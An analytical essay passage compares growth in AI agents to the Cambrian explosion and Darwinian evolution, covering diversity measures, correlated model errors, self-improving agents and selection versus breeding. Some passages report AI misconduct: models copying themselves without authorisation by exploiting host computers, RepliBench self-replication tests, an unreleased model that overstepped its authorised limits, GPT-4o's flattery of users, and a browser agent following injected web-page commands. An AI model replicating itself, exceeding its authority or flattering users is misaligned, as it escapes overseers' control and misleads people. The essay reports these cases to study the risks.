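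Software can also produce architectures faster than people can name them. *LEMUR 2* (2026) includes image-captioning networks designed by a language model. A single project could yield more than 142 architectures if every working network counts as one, but there might have been almost no growth since 2024 if only those in wide use count.

The idea of saturation could still hold under a stricter count. Most leading language models still use the transformer architecture, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, and many of the designs in the table modify it or replace one of its parts. If only a basic change in layout counted as a new kind, there might be very few after 2017. That pattern would be closer to the Cambrian than Spiro's logistic curve is, since many animal body plans appeared early and later evolution mostly produced variations on them. Testing this would require deciding which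 changes are basic before counting them.

Growth can resume after a plateau. In 1981 the palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski divided marine animals into three faunas, and the diversity of each tended to follow a logistic curve. The Cambrian fauna levelled off and declined, but a second fauna, rich in shelled animals called brachiopods, expanded in the Ordovician. A curve fitted only to the Cambrian fauna could match it closely and still badly underestimate how much marine life would later diversify.

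### Inventing the same thing several times

Spiro also lists 14 features of neural networks that he says researchers invented independently between three and five times. Biologists call the equivalent in nature convergent evolution, as when octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar camera-like eyes from ancestors without them. Convergence suggests that a problem has only a few good solutions, and Spiro predicts that researchers will reinvent attention and normalisation as AI spreads into robotics and materials science. Attention lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others, and normalisation keeps the numbers inside it within a manageable range.

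Octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes independently, but AI researchers can read about each other's designs. Layer normalisation, published in 2016, was a response to batch normalisation, published the year before. Counting these as two independent inventions would mistake borrowing for convergence. Spiro counts inventions as independent if they came from different research groups working in different fields. Under a stricter rule, which excludes shared authors, he says the most convergent features still have more than three origins. He concedes that researchers may have picked up ideas through conferences and preprints, and describes his counts as upper limits.

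Convergence is also awkward evidence for a Cambrian comparison. If separate lines of research keep arriving at attention and normalisation, their networks are becoming more alike, whereas disparity rose during the Cambrian.

### What a shared pattern says about causes

Perhaps almost any system with many specialised parts would produce results like Spiro's. If you remove random parts from a car, most removals will make it worse, some will make little difference and a few will make it faster by reducing its weight, but this doesn't show that the car evolved by natural selection.

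Spiro can accept much of this, because he doesn't claim that AI and organisms share a mechanism. He argues that the pattern depends on the fitness landscape, a map from every possible design to how well it performs, and not on whether people or nature do the selecting. He gives a better reply in his follow-up study, which ran 1,584 ablations (removals of parts) on Pythia 410M, a small language model, at eight saved stages of its training. Early on, almost all removals had the same negligible effect. The heavy-tailed distribution appeared only as training went on. The network had the same parts throughout, so having many parts is not enough to produce the pattern unless they take on different functions.

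That answers the objection about modular systems, but it also weakens the link to evolution. Pythia is a single network that its developers trained by repeated adjustment. It had no offspring, and there were no rival versions of which some left more copies than others. If the pattern still appears in Pythia, finding it in AI architectures is not evidence that they evolved by natural selection or underwent a radiation.

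Theoretical biologists face the same difficulty in inferring a distribution's cause. *Universal Features of Fitness Landscapes Across Fitness Landscape Models* (Lifschytz, 2025) compares the distributions produced by three standard fitness landscape models. Researchers cannot use a feature common to all three to determine which model is right.

Experimental evidence suggests that the source of new variants matters as well as the landscape. *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* reports that when *E. coli* began to produce different kinds of mutation, the share that were beneficial rose immediately and substantially. In AI, new variants come from engineers, who choose what to try, and increasingly from language models that propose designs for them.

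The logistic curve does not identify a cause either. The number of architectures could level off because they have filled the available niches, because funding moved to larger versions of existing models, or because the person compiling the list stopped finding new names. If the niches are full, new architectures should do badly in fields that already have many, whereas if funding moved, they should do well if somebody paid to develop them.

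### The data that would settle it

A proper test of the analogy needs a catalogue of agents, beginning with AutoGPT and BabyAGI in early 2023. It should include failed agents and record when each agent appeared and when people stopped using it. Spiro's cumulative total cannot show extinctions, so it cannot distinguish 125 living designs from 10 living designs and 115 abandoned ones. Usage figures would also help, because a list counts a popular assistant and a project with three users equally.

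Each entry would record the agent's base model, scaffold, tools, memory and code origin. Public code repositories store much of this history, including which projects copied which, so researchers could often tell borrowing from independent invention. They would then score every agent on characters fixed in advance, such as whether it rewrites its own instructions or divides work among several models. Some characters should describe behaviour, because agents built differently may make the same mistakes.

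Those scores would let researchers measure disparity and diversity separately over time. If disparity rose sharply soon after models became reliable enough for long tasks, and later agents were mostly variations on existing designs, that would support the Cambrian comparison. If the number of agents multiplied while their disparity stayed low, a better comparison would be the Galápagos finches, or a popular product with many imitators.

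The catalogue would need a control group of products that nobody calls an explosion of life, such as web browsers or mobile phone apps. If the curves for agents and browsers matched, they would show only how new products spread. Researchers could also run ablations on the agents, for instance by deleting a programming agent's progress file and giving it the same 100 tasks again. They would have to publish every result, including those where the agent did better without the removed part.

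## Whether there are many kinds of agent or many copies of a few

Nobody has published such a catalogue, but smaller surveys and experiments give some idea of how much of the growth in agents is growth in variety rather than in number, the distinction the blogger raised against Pratt. The answer depends on which part of an agent they examine. Two agents can differ in their base model, their scaffold, their tools and memory, or their role, meaning the job and character their instructions give them.

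### Measuring variety

A plain count of kinds ignores how common each one is. Ecologists often use the effective number of kinds instead, which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of agents that belong to kind i. D equals the number of kinds when all are equally common, and falls towards 1 as one kind comes to dominate.

Suppose 1,000 agents run on three base models, with 600 on the first, 300 on the second and 100 on the third. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90. The effective number of models is the exponential of the entropy, about 2.5, and it stays the same if the population grows to a million agents in the same proportions.

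Suppose the same 1,000 agents are split evenly among 50 roles. Counting by role gives an effective number of 50. Counting each pairing of a role with a base model as a kind gives about 123, if every role has the same mix of models. A company could truthfully advertise any of these figures for the same agents.

The effective number also ignores disparity, since it treats two nearly identical models as no more alike than two unrelated ones. A simple measure of disparity is the average difference between two agents picked at random. In the example, two random agents run on different base models 54 per cent of the time. If any two of the models act differently in 10 per cent of situations, the average difference is 5.4 per cent. If half of the first model's agents then moved to an identical model sold under another name, the effective number would rise to 3.7, but the average difference would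 not change.

### Base models

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025 in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They selected these from 95 candidates, keeping general-purpose products that anyone could use without programming and that either attracted wide interest or came from a major developer. For each agent, they filled in 45 fields from public documents and ran no tests of their own.

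The AI Agent Index reports that nearly all of the 30 products it covers rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of model. That is a little strong, because five of the products come from companies incorporated in China, and Chinese developers run their own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make ten of the 30 products listed on the Index's website. Most of the remaining developers build on models that those three companies also sell to the developers' rivals.

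Nine of the 13 products for businesses let customers choose among models from different companies. Zapier's agents, for example, can run on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or open-source models, according to the AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents* entry. This makes the concentration less rigid than it looks. But the survey has no figures on how many customers choose each model, so nobody can use it to calculate an effective number. It can't show a trend either, because the previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), covered 67 systems under different criteria.

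Three families of model could still provide a lot of disparity if they behaved very differently. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared how more than 70 models answered 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 answers per request from each model. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored pairs of answers for similarity, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both produced the phrase "sleek, without compromising".

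These scores are less striking when the comparison is fair. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, and they acknowledge that this isn't a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs.

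Schaeffer and colleagues also asked each of 15 newer models 50 times for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 across all the answers, some of which offered several, and 1.9 among the 617 answers that gave just one. People might not vary more, since the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. A small pilot with human writers didn't settle this, because the researchers suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

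Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

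More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In the 71-model data, an increase of one standard deviation in the accuracy of either model in a pair was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, compared with only 2.2 points for having the same developer. If this pattern holds as models improve, base models will make increasingly similar errors.

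The random baseline probably exaggerates the problem, because even unrelated models would choose some of the same tempting wrong answers. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reports that estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear depending on the choice of baseline, models and questions. There is also some evidence of real differences between models. In coding tests by the web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026), Claude Fable 5's failures came mostly from working in the wrong files, while the GPT-5.6 models usually found the right files but fixed them incorrectly. This evidence is weak because each model failed only a handful of times.

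The diversity of base models has certainly risen. Kim and colleagues mention one public leaderboard with over 2,000 of them. There is much less evidence that their disparity has risen, and the results on accuracy suggest that it may be falling among the best models, which most agents use.

### Scaffolds, tools and memory

Scaffolds are harder to compare because companies keep most of them secret. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, 23 are fully closed and seven have a public scaffold. The researchers sort the products into 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 platforms for business tasks, which differ in how much they involve the user. Chat agents usually stop and wait after each turn, browser agents often run until they finish, and many business agents start by themselves when an email arrives or a database changes.

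These differences concern who starts the loop and who can interrupt it, so The Decoder's observation that agents almost always follow the same loop still seems right. Business platforms can also produce many agents with hardly any change in design. A customer of HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, creates an agent by filling in a prompt template. If 10,000 customers do this, they create 10,000 agents with different instructions but the same scaffold.

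Tools are better evidence of disparity. Programming agents edit files and run commands, browser agents click and type on web pages, and eight of the 13 business platforms update customer records. Some Chinese agents can operate a phone. An agent that can only read web pages cannot delete a company's files, whatever its base model outputs, so what can go wrong depends partly on an agent's tools. Memory also varies. Claude Code keeps notes in text files, whereas Glean, which makes software for searching a company's documents, stores long-term memory in a map of the customer's data, according to the AI Agent Index's *Glean Agents* entry.

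Tools are easy to move from one agent to another, since 20 of the 30 products support the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. Products are also combining tools that could have defined separate kinds of agent. ChatGPT Agent has both a browser and a command line, which is evidence against browser agents and command-line agents becoming separate kinds.

The survey's design limits this conclusion. Staufer and colleagues excluded agents that only write code or only analyse legal documents, and disparity would be most likely to appear among such specialised agents. They also mention a separate directory of more than 600 agents and products. The directory is good evidence of diversity in tools, and disparity has probably risen somewhat too, but nobody has measured how different its entries are from one another.

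### Roles

Roles are the easiest source of diversity to add, because a developer can create one by writing a sentence. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the effect of such a sentence by telling models that they were poets known for startling imagery. The wording became far more varied, and a measure of how many independent directions the answers varied in rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The share of answers built on the most common idea fell, but many of the poets' answers were too obscure to classify, so their ideas are hard to count.

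Agents with separate roles or accounts can also make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes markets in which ten agents on one base model bet on the answers to 50 questions. Averaging the views of many forecasters normally helps because their errors partly cancel out. If N forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about this many independent ones:

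N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The correlation between agents on the same model averaged 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time.

Using different base models may help less than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By the same formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. This figure understates their independence, because an unpredictable event causes similar errors even among independent forecasters. If two careful forecasters independently give an event a 10 per cent chance and it happens, their errors are identical. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes during training.

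*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a system with 21 agents that build investment portfolios by different methods, and another that acts as chief investment officer. The paper warns that if they all use one base model, the 21 methods could become "a single hidden bet". The calculations come from ordinary software that gives different results for different methods, so the danger is in the review stage, where language models judge the portfolios and may all overlook the same problem. The paper suggests using several base models for the review, but it doesn't measure the risk.

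Moltbook, the forum for bots, has a much larger population. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that individual posts there were quite varied, but that agents ignored feedback and barely changed after interacting with others. What they wrote about seemed to depend on their base model or first prompt. By contrast, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents over a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards and converged on the norms of each community.

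Both could be partly right, since an agent can copy a community's format without changing what it writes about. A single base model can also follow different norms in different communities, because the posts an agent reads become part of its prompt. That would be one kind of agent adapting to its setting, much as a dog behaves differently at home and in the park.

It is also unclear who was posting on Moltbook. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), an analysis of the site's first three and a half days, found many duplicated posts that followed a few templates, and its author could not verify that they all came from autonomous agents. So the number of Moltbook accounts is a poor guide even to diversity. In these studies, assigning roles clearly increases the number of jobs agents do, but I would not call this disparity without evidence that the agents' behaviour differs in more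 than wording and subject.

### The shared genetic toolkit

Dependence on a few base models doesn't rule out a Cambrian pattern, because Cambrian animals also shared an old genetic toolkit. Ruiz-Trillo and colleagues trace most genes once thought unique to animals to a time before animals existed. A beetle and a jellyfish use many related genes to build very different bodies, and scaffolds and tools could perhaps turn one base model into very different agents. Researchers must examine the finished agents to measure their disparity, because sharing a base model is weak evidence of how similar they are.

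But sharing a gene is different from sharing a base model. Every animal has its own copy of its genes, and the copies in separate lineages change independently. A harmful mutation in one trilobite could spread only to its descendants. Agents that use the same commercial model usually send their requests to servers that one company controls, so a bad update can reach all of them on the same day.

Animals do share some weaknesses. Cyanide kills almost all of them because it blocks an enzyme their cells need to get energy from oxygen. But a new mutation could not have suddenly given beetles and jellyfish the same weakness.

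If each base model in the earlier example has a 1 per cent chance per month of developing a serious flaw, an average of 10 of the 1,000 agents will be affected each month. The average would be the same if every agent had its own model with its own 1 per cent risk, but the monthly number would then nearly always be between 0 and 20. With three shared models, there is a 1 per cent chance each month that at least 600 agents get the flaw together.

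Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. People who used ChatGPT for different purposes had all received the same flaw. This was mainly a failure of a chatbot, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. Sharing a model also had an advantage, because OpenAI could repair every copy at once.

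Staufer and colleagues warn that outages, price changes and declines in safety could spread through agents in the same way, but they don't document a case. They do describe a weakness that two browser agents shared. In 2025 security researchers found that Perplexity's Comet could follow commands in the text of a malicious web page, and Opera Neon had similar vulnerabilities. The cause may be the agents' design, because any agent that adds untrusted text to its prompt runs this risk. Outsiders can't easily check whether a shared base model contributed, since the AI Agent Index lists Comet's model only as "unsure".

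Ecologists distinguish functional diversity, the range of jobs that the members of a system do, from response diversity, which is how differently members that do the same job react to a disturbance. Three fish species that all eat algae protect a reef better if they don't all die in the same heatwave. Adding roles to a base model increases functional diversity, but a company that uses one agent to check another needs response diversity.

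Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a measure that would predict when models make the same mistakes. They compressed the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended requests. If two models' answers compressed together take up little more space than one model's answers compressed alone, the models share many patterns. They corrected for how often each character appeared, then checked whether pairs with fewer shared patterns also shared fewer mistakes on ten unrelated tests. Because some wrong answers are tempting to many models, they used the other models to estimate how often two wrong models would agree on each question.

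Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the pairs of models with the most similar patterns and about half that, 0.086, among the least similar. When pairs were compared by the meaning of their answers instead, the scores were almost the same, at 0.141 and 0.139. Two models can therefore give different-sounding answers and still tend to fail together. The study covers models without scaffolds or tools and shows an association, so it doesn't establish that deliberately mixing such models would make a group of agents safer.

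### What a rise in disparity would look like

Disparity among base models would be rising if each year's best models shared fewer mistakes with each other than the previous year's did, after the same correction for tempting answers. The models would have to be about equally accurate, because a weak model can easily make unusual mistakes. More companies selling models would not be enough to show this.

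For whole agents, researchers could draw a random sample of 100 from a catalogue each year, so that growth in numbers would not look like growth in variety. A rise in the average difference between two agents would be good evidence of disparity, especially if agents came to differ more in how they plan, remember and recover from errors, and not only in their roles.

Researchers could also extend the AutoGPT test to current agents by swapping the base models of two agents. If each agent kept its own pattern of successes and failures, most of the difference between them would lie in their scaffolds, tools or memory. If the patterns moved with the models, the rest of the design would matter less. Researchers could swap roles even more easily, by giving one agent a specialist's instructions and tools. If that agent could then match the specialist, the two would be the same kind of agent in different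 roles.

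## Whether agents inherit, vary and multiply by themselves

The biologists who wrote about "evolvable AI" expect agents to meet every criterion for genuine Darwinian evolution soon, according to an announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Hendrycks thinks commercial AI already does. Both could be right, because the usual criteria, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970, are only variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. These can be met no matter who makes the copies, and Boudry and Friederich point out that dog breeding meets them. So it also matters how much people still contribute to meeting each criterion.

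### What a copy inherits

An agent's copy can inherit the base model's weights (the numbers set by training), the prompt, the contents of memory, the scaffold's code, and skills (written instructions and small programs for a particular job). These parts can be copied separately. Prompts and skills are mostly short text files that anyone with access can copy in a second. Weights are much larger, and outsiders can copy them only if the developer has published them. A copy of an agent that runs on a commercial model therefore inherits only the other parts.

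Digital copying is also extremely accurate. Boudry and Friederich cite an error rate of at most one in ten billion letters for DNA in complex cells, after repair. Software can check a copied file against the original and fix any error it finds. But evolution by selection requires copies that differ. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as only marginally Darwinian because, although some spread faster than others, they don't mutate. Nearly all the variation among agents has to come from somebody or something changing the files.

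Animals inherit almost everything from their parents, so biologists can draw their descent as a branching tree. A tree works less well when traits also pass between lineages, which is called horizontal transfer. A developer who finds a good skill for reading invoices in one AI agent can add it to fifty unrelated agents the same day. An agent might combine one company's weights, another's scaffold and a prompt adapted from a stranger's project, in which case no single agent is its parent. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection has less effect as lineages mix in this way.

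That is probably too strong. Bacteria swap genes often, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, and antibiotic resistance spreads partly because resistance genes pass from one species to another. Selection can favour the gene even though the bacteria carrying it are unrelated. A skill that makes agents more popular could spread the same way among agents that otherwise have nothing in common. Horizontal transfer is a bigger problem for the Cambrian comparison, because arthropods and vertebrates have kept separate body plans for over 500 million years, while a developer can combine two agent designs in a week.

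### Model families on Hugging Face

The best data on inheritance in AI concern models rather than whole agents. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models for others to use and modify. Many are listed with the model they came from. Most of these descendants are fine-tuned versions, which have had further training, or quantised versions, which store the weights less precisely to save space.

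One family of models begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct descendants, but only two of those have descendants of their own. Other lineages reach almost 40 generations. Some models therefore have many more descendants than others, but it is less clear why. A model may attract developers because it works well or because a famous company released it, and its descendants could inherit only the first of these advantages.

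Laufer and colleagues compared models by the labels on their pages, such as licence, language and task. Members of a family were more alike than random pairs, as in biology. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more like each other than like the parent, whereas random mutation would make them differ more from each other. If a parent has 100 yes-or-no traits and each child flips ten at random, each child differs from the parent in ten traits, and the siblings differ from each other in about 18. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if they share many of their changes. If eight of the ten flips are the same in both children, the siblings differ in only about four traits.

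Developers who fine-tune models tend to want the same things. For example, models that list many languages usually have children that list only one or a few, most often English. But some of the resemblance may arise because fine-tuning software fills in part of a model's page. About 30 per cent of derived models carry a notice that the text was automatically generated. Two siblings could therefore have nearly identical pages and behave quite differently. Laufer and colleagues treat the labels as a model's DNA but admit that the analogy is imperfect, and they suggest comparing the weights themselves.

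The family trees are also incomplete. Two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 count as unrelated because each has its own entry with no declared parent. The comparison of relatives excludes merges, in which a developer combines the weights of two or more models. Laufer and colleagues liken merging to sexual reproduction. Merging is still much rarer than fine-tuning, but they think that if it becomes common, nearly all the models on the site could be connected in one network.

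### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Mutations in animals arise regardless of whether they will help. Engineers change an agent because they have some reason to expect an improvement, and a language model can now propose such changes too. The clearest worked example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe and test. Its name refers to a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests.

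The system started with one simple programming agent, which had a command line and a tool for viewing and editing files. Each round went as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high test scores and few children.
2. The parent goes through the records of its own tests, and the base model proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
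4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, then more if it does well enough.
5. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The preference for agents with few children gives unpromising lines a chance to continue. In a simplified version of the rule, the system divides an agent's score by its number of children plus one. An agent that solves 50 per cent of the tasks and has four children gets 10, while one that solves 20 per cent and has none gets 20, so the weaker agent is twice as likely to become a parent.

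After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On the whole of Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best agent had scored 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection. Such a drop is normal when the winner is chosen on a small sample, because luck as well as ability probably contributed to its score there.

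The improvements were ordinary engineering. Later agents could view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single piece of text, and make several attempts at a task before choosing the best. These changes also helped when Zhang and colleagues switched the base model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during its run. The original agent then solved 19 per cent of a larger set of SWE-bench tasks, and the improved one solved 59.5 per cent. This is good evidence that a scaffold can inherit improvements independently of the weights.

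The Darwin Gödel Machine was poor at predicting which changes would help. Two of the changes leading to its best SWE-bench agent lowered the score, and the system recovered only because it could keep building on agents that weren't the current best. In a version that kept only the latest agent, one bad change made later progress harder. In another, the original agent wrote all the changes, and the gains soon levelled off. The system therefore lies somewhere between blind mutation and engineering, since it makes informed guesses that are often wrong and uses a test to select among them.

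Humans controlled reproduction entirely. Zhang and colleagues chose the tests and wrote the rule for picking parents, which the agents could not alter. The base model's weights stayed frozen. The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits, and a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a good deal in fees for the base model. Boudry compares the system to corn breeding and Ray's Tierra to bacteria evolving under antibiotics. Both comparisons seem right.

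Later systems have made other parts of the design less fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the performance of its whole clade (the agent and all its descendants). An agent that scores 30 per cent but has descendants that score 55 could therefore rate as a better parent than one that scores 50 but has weak descendants. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a newer system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

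These systems give agents more control over variation, which is different from control over copying. An agent that can rewrite how it improves is still trying to pass a test that people chose, if people still choose the test. Some of the new variation doesn't involve copying. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one unbroken run. That is closer to learning than to evolution unless other agents inherit the revised files.

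### Who starts and pays for each copy

People start almost all copies of agents, either directly or by setting a rule, such as launching another copy whenever customers have to wait. Programming agents can also start subagents, temporary helpers that take on part of a job. No person orders each subagent, but the user pays for them all, and the account's owner can stop them all. They normally end with the job, and they leave no descendants to compete with anyone.

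*Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on robots that can reproduce, recommends keeping control of reproduction by confining it to a central facility, which could limit how many robots it makes each day, test each one before release and shut the whole process down. Companies that sell access to base models already have similar control over agents that use those models, but not over agents that run on published weights.

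In April 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test whether agents could copy themselves without help. The tasks fall into 20 groups and cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights, setting up the copy on another machine and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number of groups fell to nine. Models had trouble passing identity checks and keeping a copy running reliably.

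The Institute reported in December 2025 that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025. It cautioned that the tests were simplified and controlled, and that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Part of the reason is that errors accumulate on long jobs. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four stages would get through all four only about 13 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts would improve those odds, but outside a test each failure might alert someone. The Institute's figures are for models from 2025 or earlier, and current models are probably better at these tasks.

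Müller and colleagues think the danger is nearer than the Institute's caution suggests. They cite Pan and colleagues (2025), who reported AI systems that replicated without being explicitly told to, and Air and colleagues (2026), who reported models that copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. These experiments are good evidence that current systems can copy themselves. Müller and colleagues accept that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but say it makes uncontrolled evolution possible.

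A population of agents can sustain itself only if each agent leaves, on average, at least one successor before it runs out of money or somebody shuts it down. If an agent takes ten weeks to set up a copy and defenders remove each agent after about five, it leaves half a successor on average. A hundred such agents would have about 50 successors, then 25, and soon none. If they went undetected for 20 weeks instead, their numbers would double each generation. Agents with the same copying skill could therefore die out or multiply rapidly, and tests of that skill alone cannot show which to expect.

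By early October 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed an agent that paid its own costs, copied itself and kept running without human involvement. Müller and colleagues have good reason to cite such a case, but they cite experiments instead. This doesn't prove that no such agent exists, since one trying to avoid attention might go unnoticed. But a large and growing population would be much harder to miss, because it would leave traces in hosting bills and network traffic.

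### Selection and redesign in one equation

Agents' traits can change over time through selection or through changes that happen between parent and copy. The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses, separates the two. In a hypothetical population, each agent has a caution score between 0 and 1. Half the agents score 0.8 and leave one copy each. The other half score 0.4 and leave three copies each, perhaps because customers like agents that ask fewer questions.

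The average score starts at 0.6. In the next generation there are three low-scoring agents for every high-scoring one, so without other changes the average would be 0.5. Now let developers retrain every copy and add 0.2 to its score. The high-scoring copies reach 1.0, the low-scoring ones reach 0.6, and the average is 0.7. In the notation of the equation, where w is the number of copies and z is the score:

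Selection: Cov(w, z)/w̄ = −0.2/2 = −0.1

Redesign: E(wΔz)/w̄ = 0.4/2 = +0.2

The average rises by 0.1 even though selection works against caution, so the two averages alone could wrongly suggest that the market rewards cautious agents. If the developers stopped retraining and customers' tastes stayed the same, the average would fall to 0.64 in the next generation and then approach 0.6. It would go no lower, because selection can only favour scores that some agents already have.

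The calculation also helps make sense of the Hugging Face data. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15 per cent of fine-tuned models had a different licence from their parent. Most of these changes were from restrictive licences to more permissive ones. For example, Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same terms, but many descendants of Gemma have a licence without them. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure from the market or developers' habits outweighs the fear of legal action.

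That may well be right, but the pressure acts on people while they make the copy, so it counts as redesign. Selection would mean that models with permissive licences have more descendants. Redesign and selection can act in the same direction or in opposite directions. Researchers could check for selection by counting the descendants of models with each type of licence.

Horizontal transfer makes this accounting harder, because the equation assumes that every copy has an identifiable parent. For agents with parts from several sources, researchers would have to apply the equation separately to prompts, scaffolds and weights, and the results might differ. For example, selection could favour a scaffold while the base model it usually runs on becomes less common.

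### Breeding or natural selection

Boudry and Friederich think "domestication" describes AI development better than natural selection does. Their test, taken from biology, is whether people control reproduction. By that test dogs are domesticated, but house cats are only partly so, since most choose their own mates. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI decided to build it and chose what to aim for, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and left altered copies of itself.

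Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's minimal conditions to show that AI is subject to it, then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody is choosing which variants reproduce. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from breeding. Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI would not necessarily be safe, because the result depends on what the breeders want, and people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI.

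Hendrycks anticipated part of this in an appendix. He sees little use in distinguishing natural from artificial selection, because people under competitive pressure select whatever keeps them in business rather than what they would ideally like. A company that refuses to build ruthless agents may only leave the market to one that will build them. Hendrycks therefore counts it as natural selection even when a developer breeds an agent to be more competitive.

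Boudry and Friederich respond with the example of aviation, where safety has risen alongside fierce competition. Passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous, regulators ground unsafe aircraft and courts award damages. Security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. The example shows that competition need not favour dangerous products, but it is less reassuring about AI agents. Passengers and airlines both want the plane to land safely, whereas the buyer of a deceptive sales agent may profit while somebody else is harmed. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, partly because it has so many uses and engineers know so little about its inner workings.

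Müller and colleagues also argue, in passages that Boudry quotes, that a company may select for docility, but online platforms then select for engagement, criminals for the ability to attack, and markets for speed to release. They say the process looks more like ecology than husbandry because so many people copy and modify published models. Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of independent breeders. If a platform favours agents that keep people hooked, he blames the platform's wish for profit, much as he would blame a tobacco company for addictive cigarettes.

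Boudry is right that having many breeders is not the same as having none. But a breeder can control which agents are copied without choosing all the traits that spread. Darwin called this "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best without planning to alter the breed. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a fair example. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings, and later said that this had probably weakened its safeguards against flattery. Users liked individual answers, and nobody at OpenAI had set out to make a flattering model, though the company still controlled how it was copied.

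Breeders also miss rare faults. Müller and colleagues argue that as systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, which limits the search for rare catastrophic failures. An agent that fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 10,000 test tasks without such a failure. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail disastrously about ten times a day. Boudry and Friederich mention a similar problem in plant breeding, where some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

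Breeders, unlike natural selection, can hold back a variant because of harm it might cause later. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to a Reuters report citing the *Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Natural selection would have removed the model only after its faults had reduced the number of its successors, and not at all if customers didn't mind the faults.

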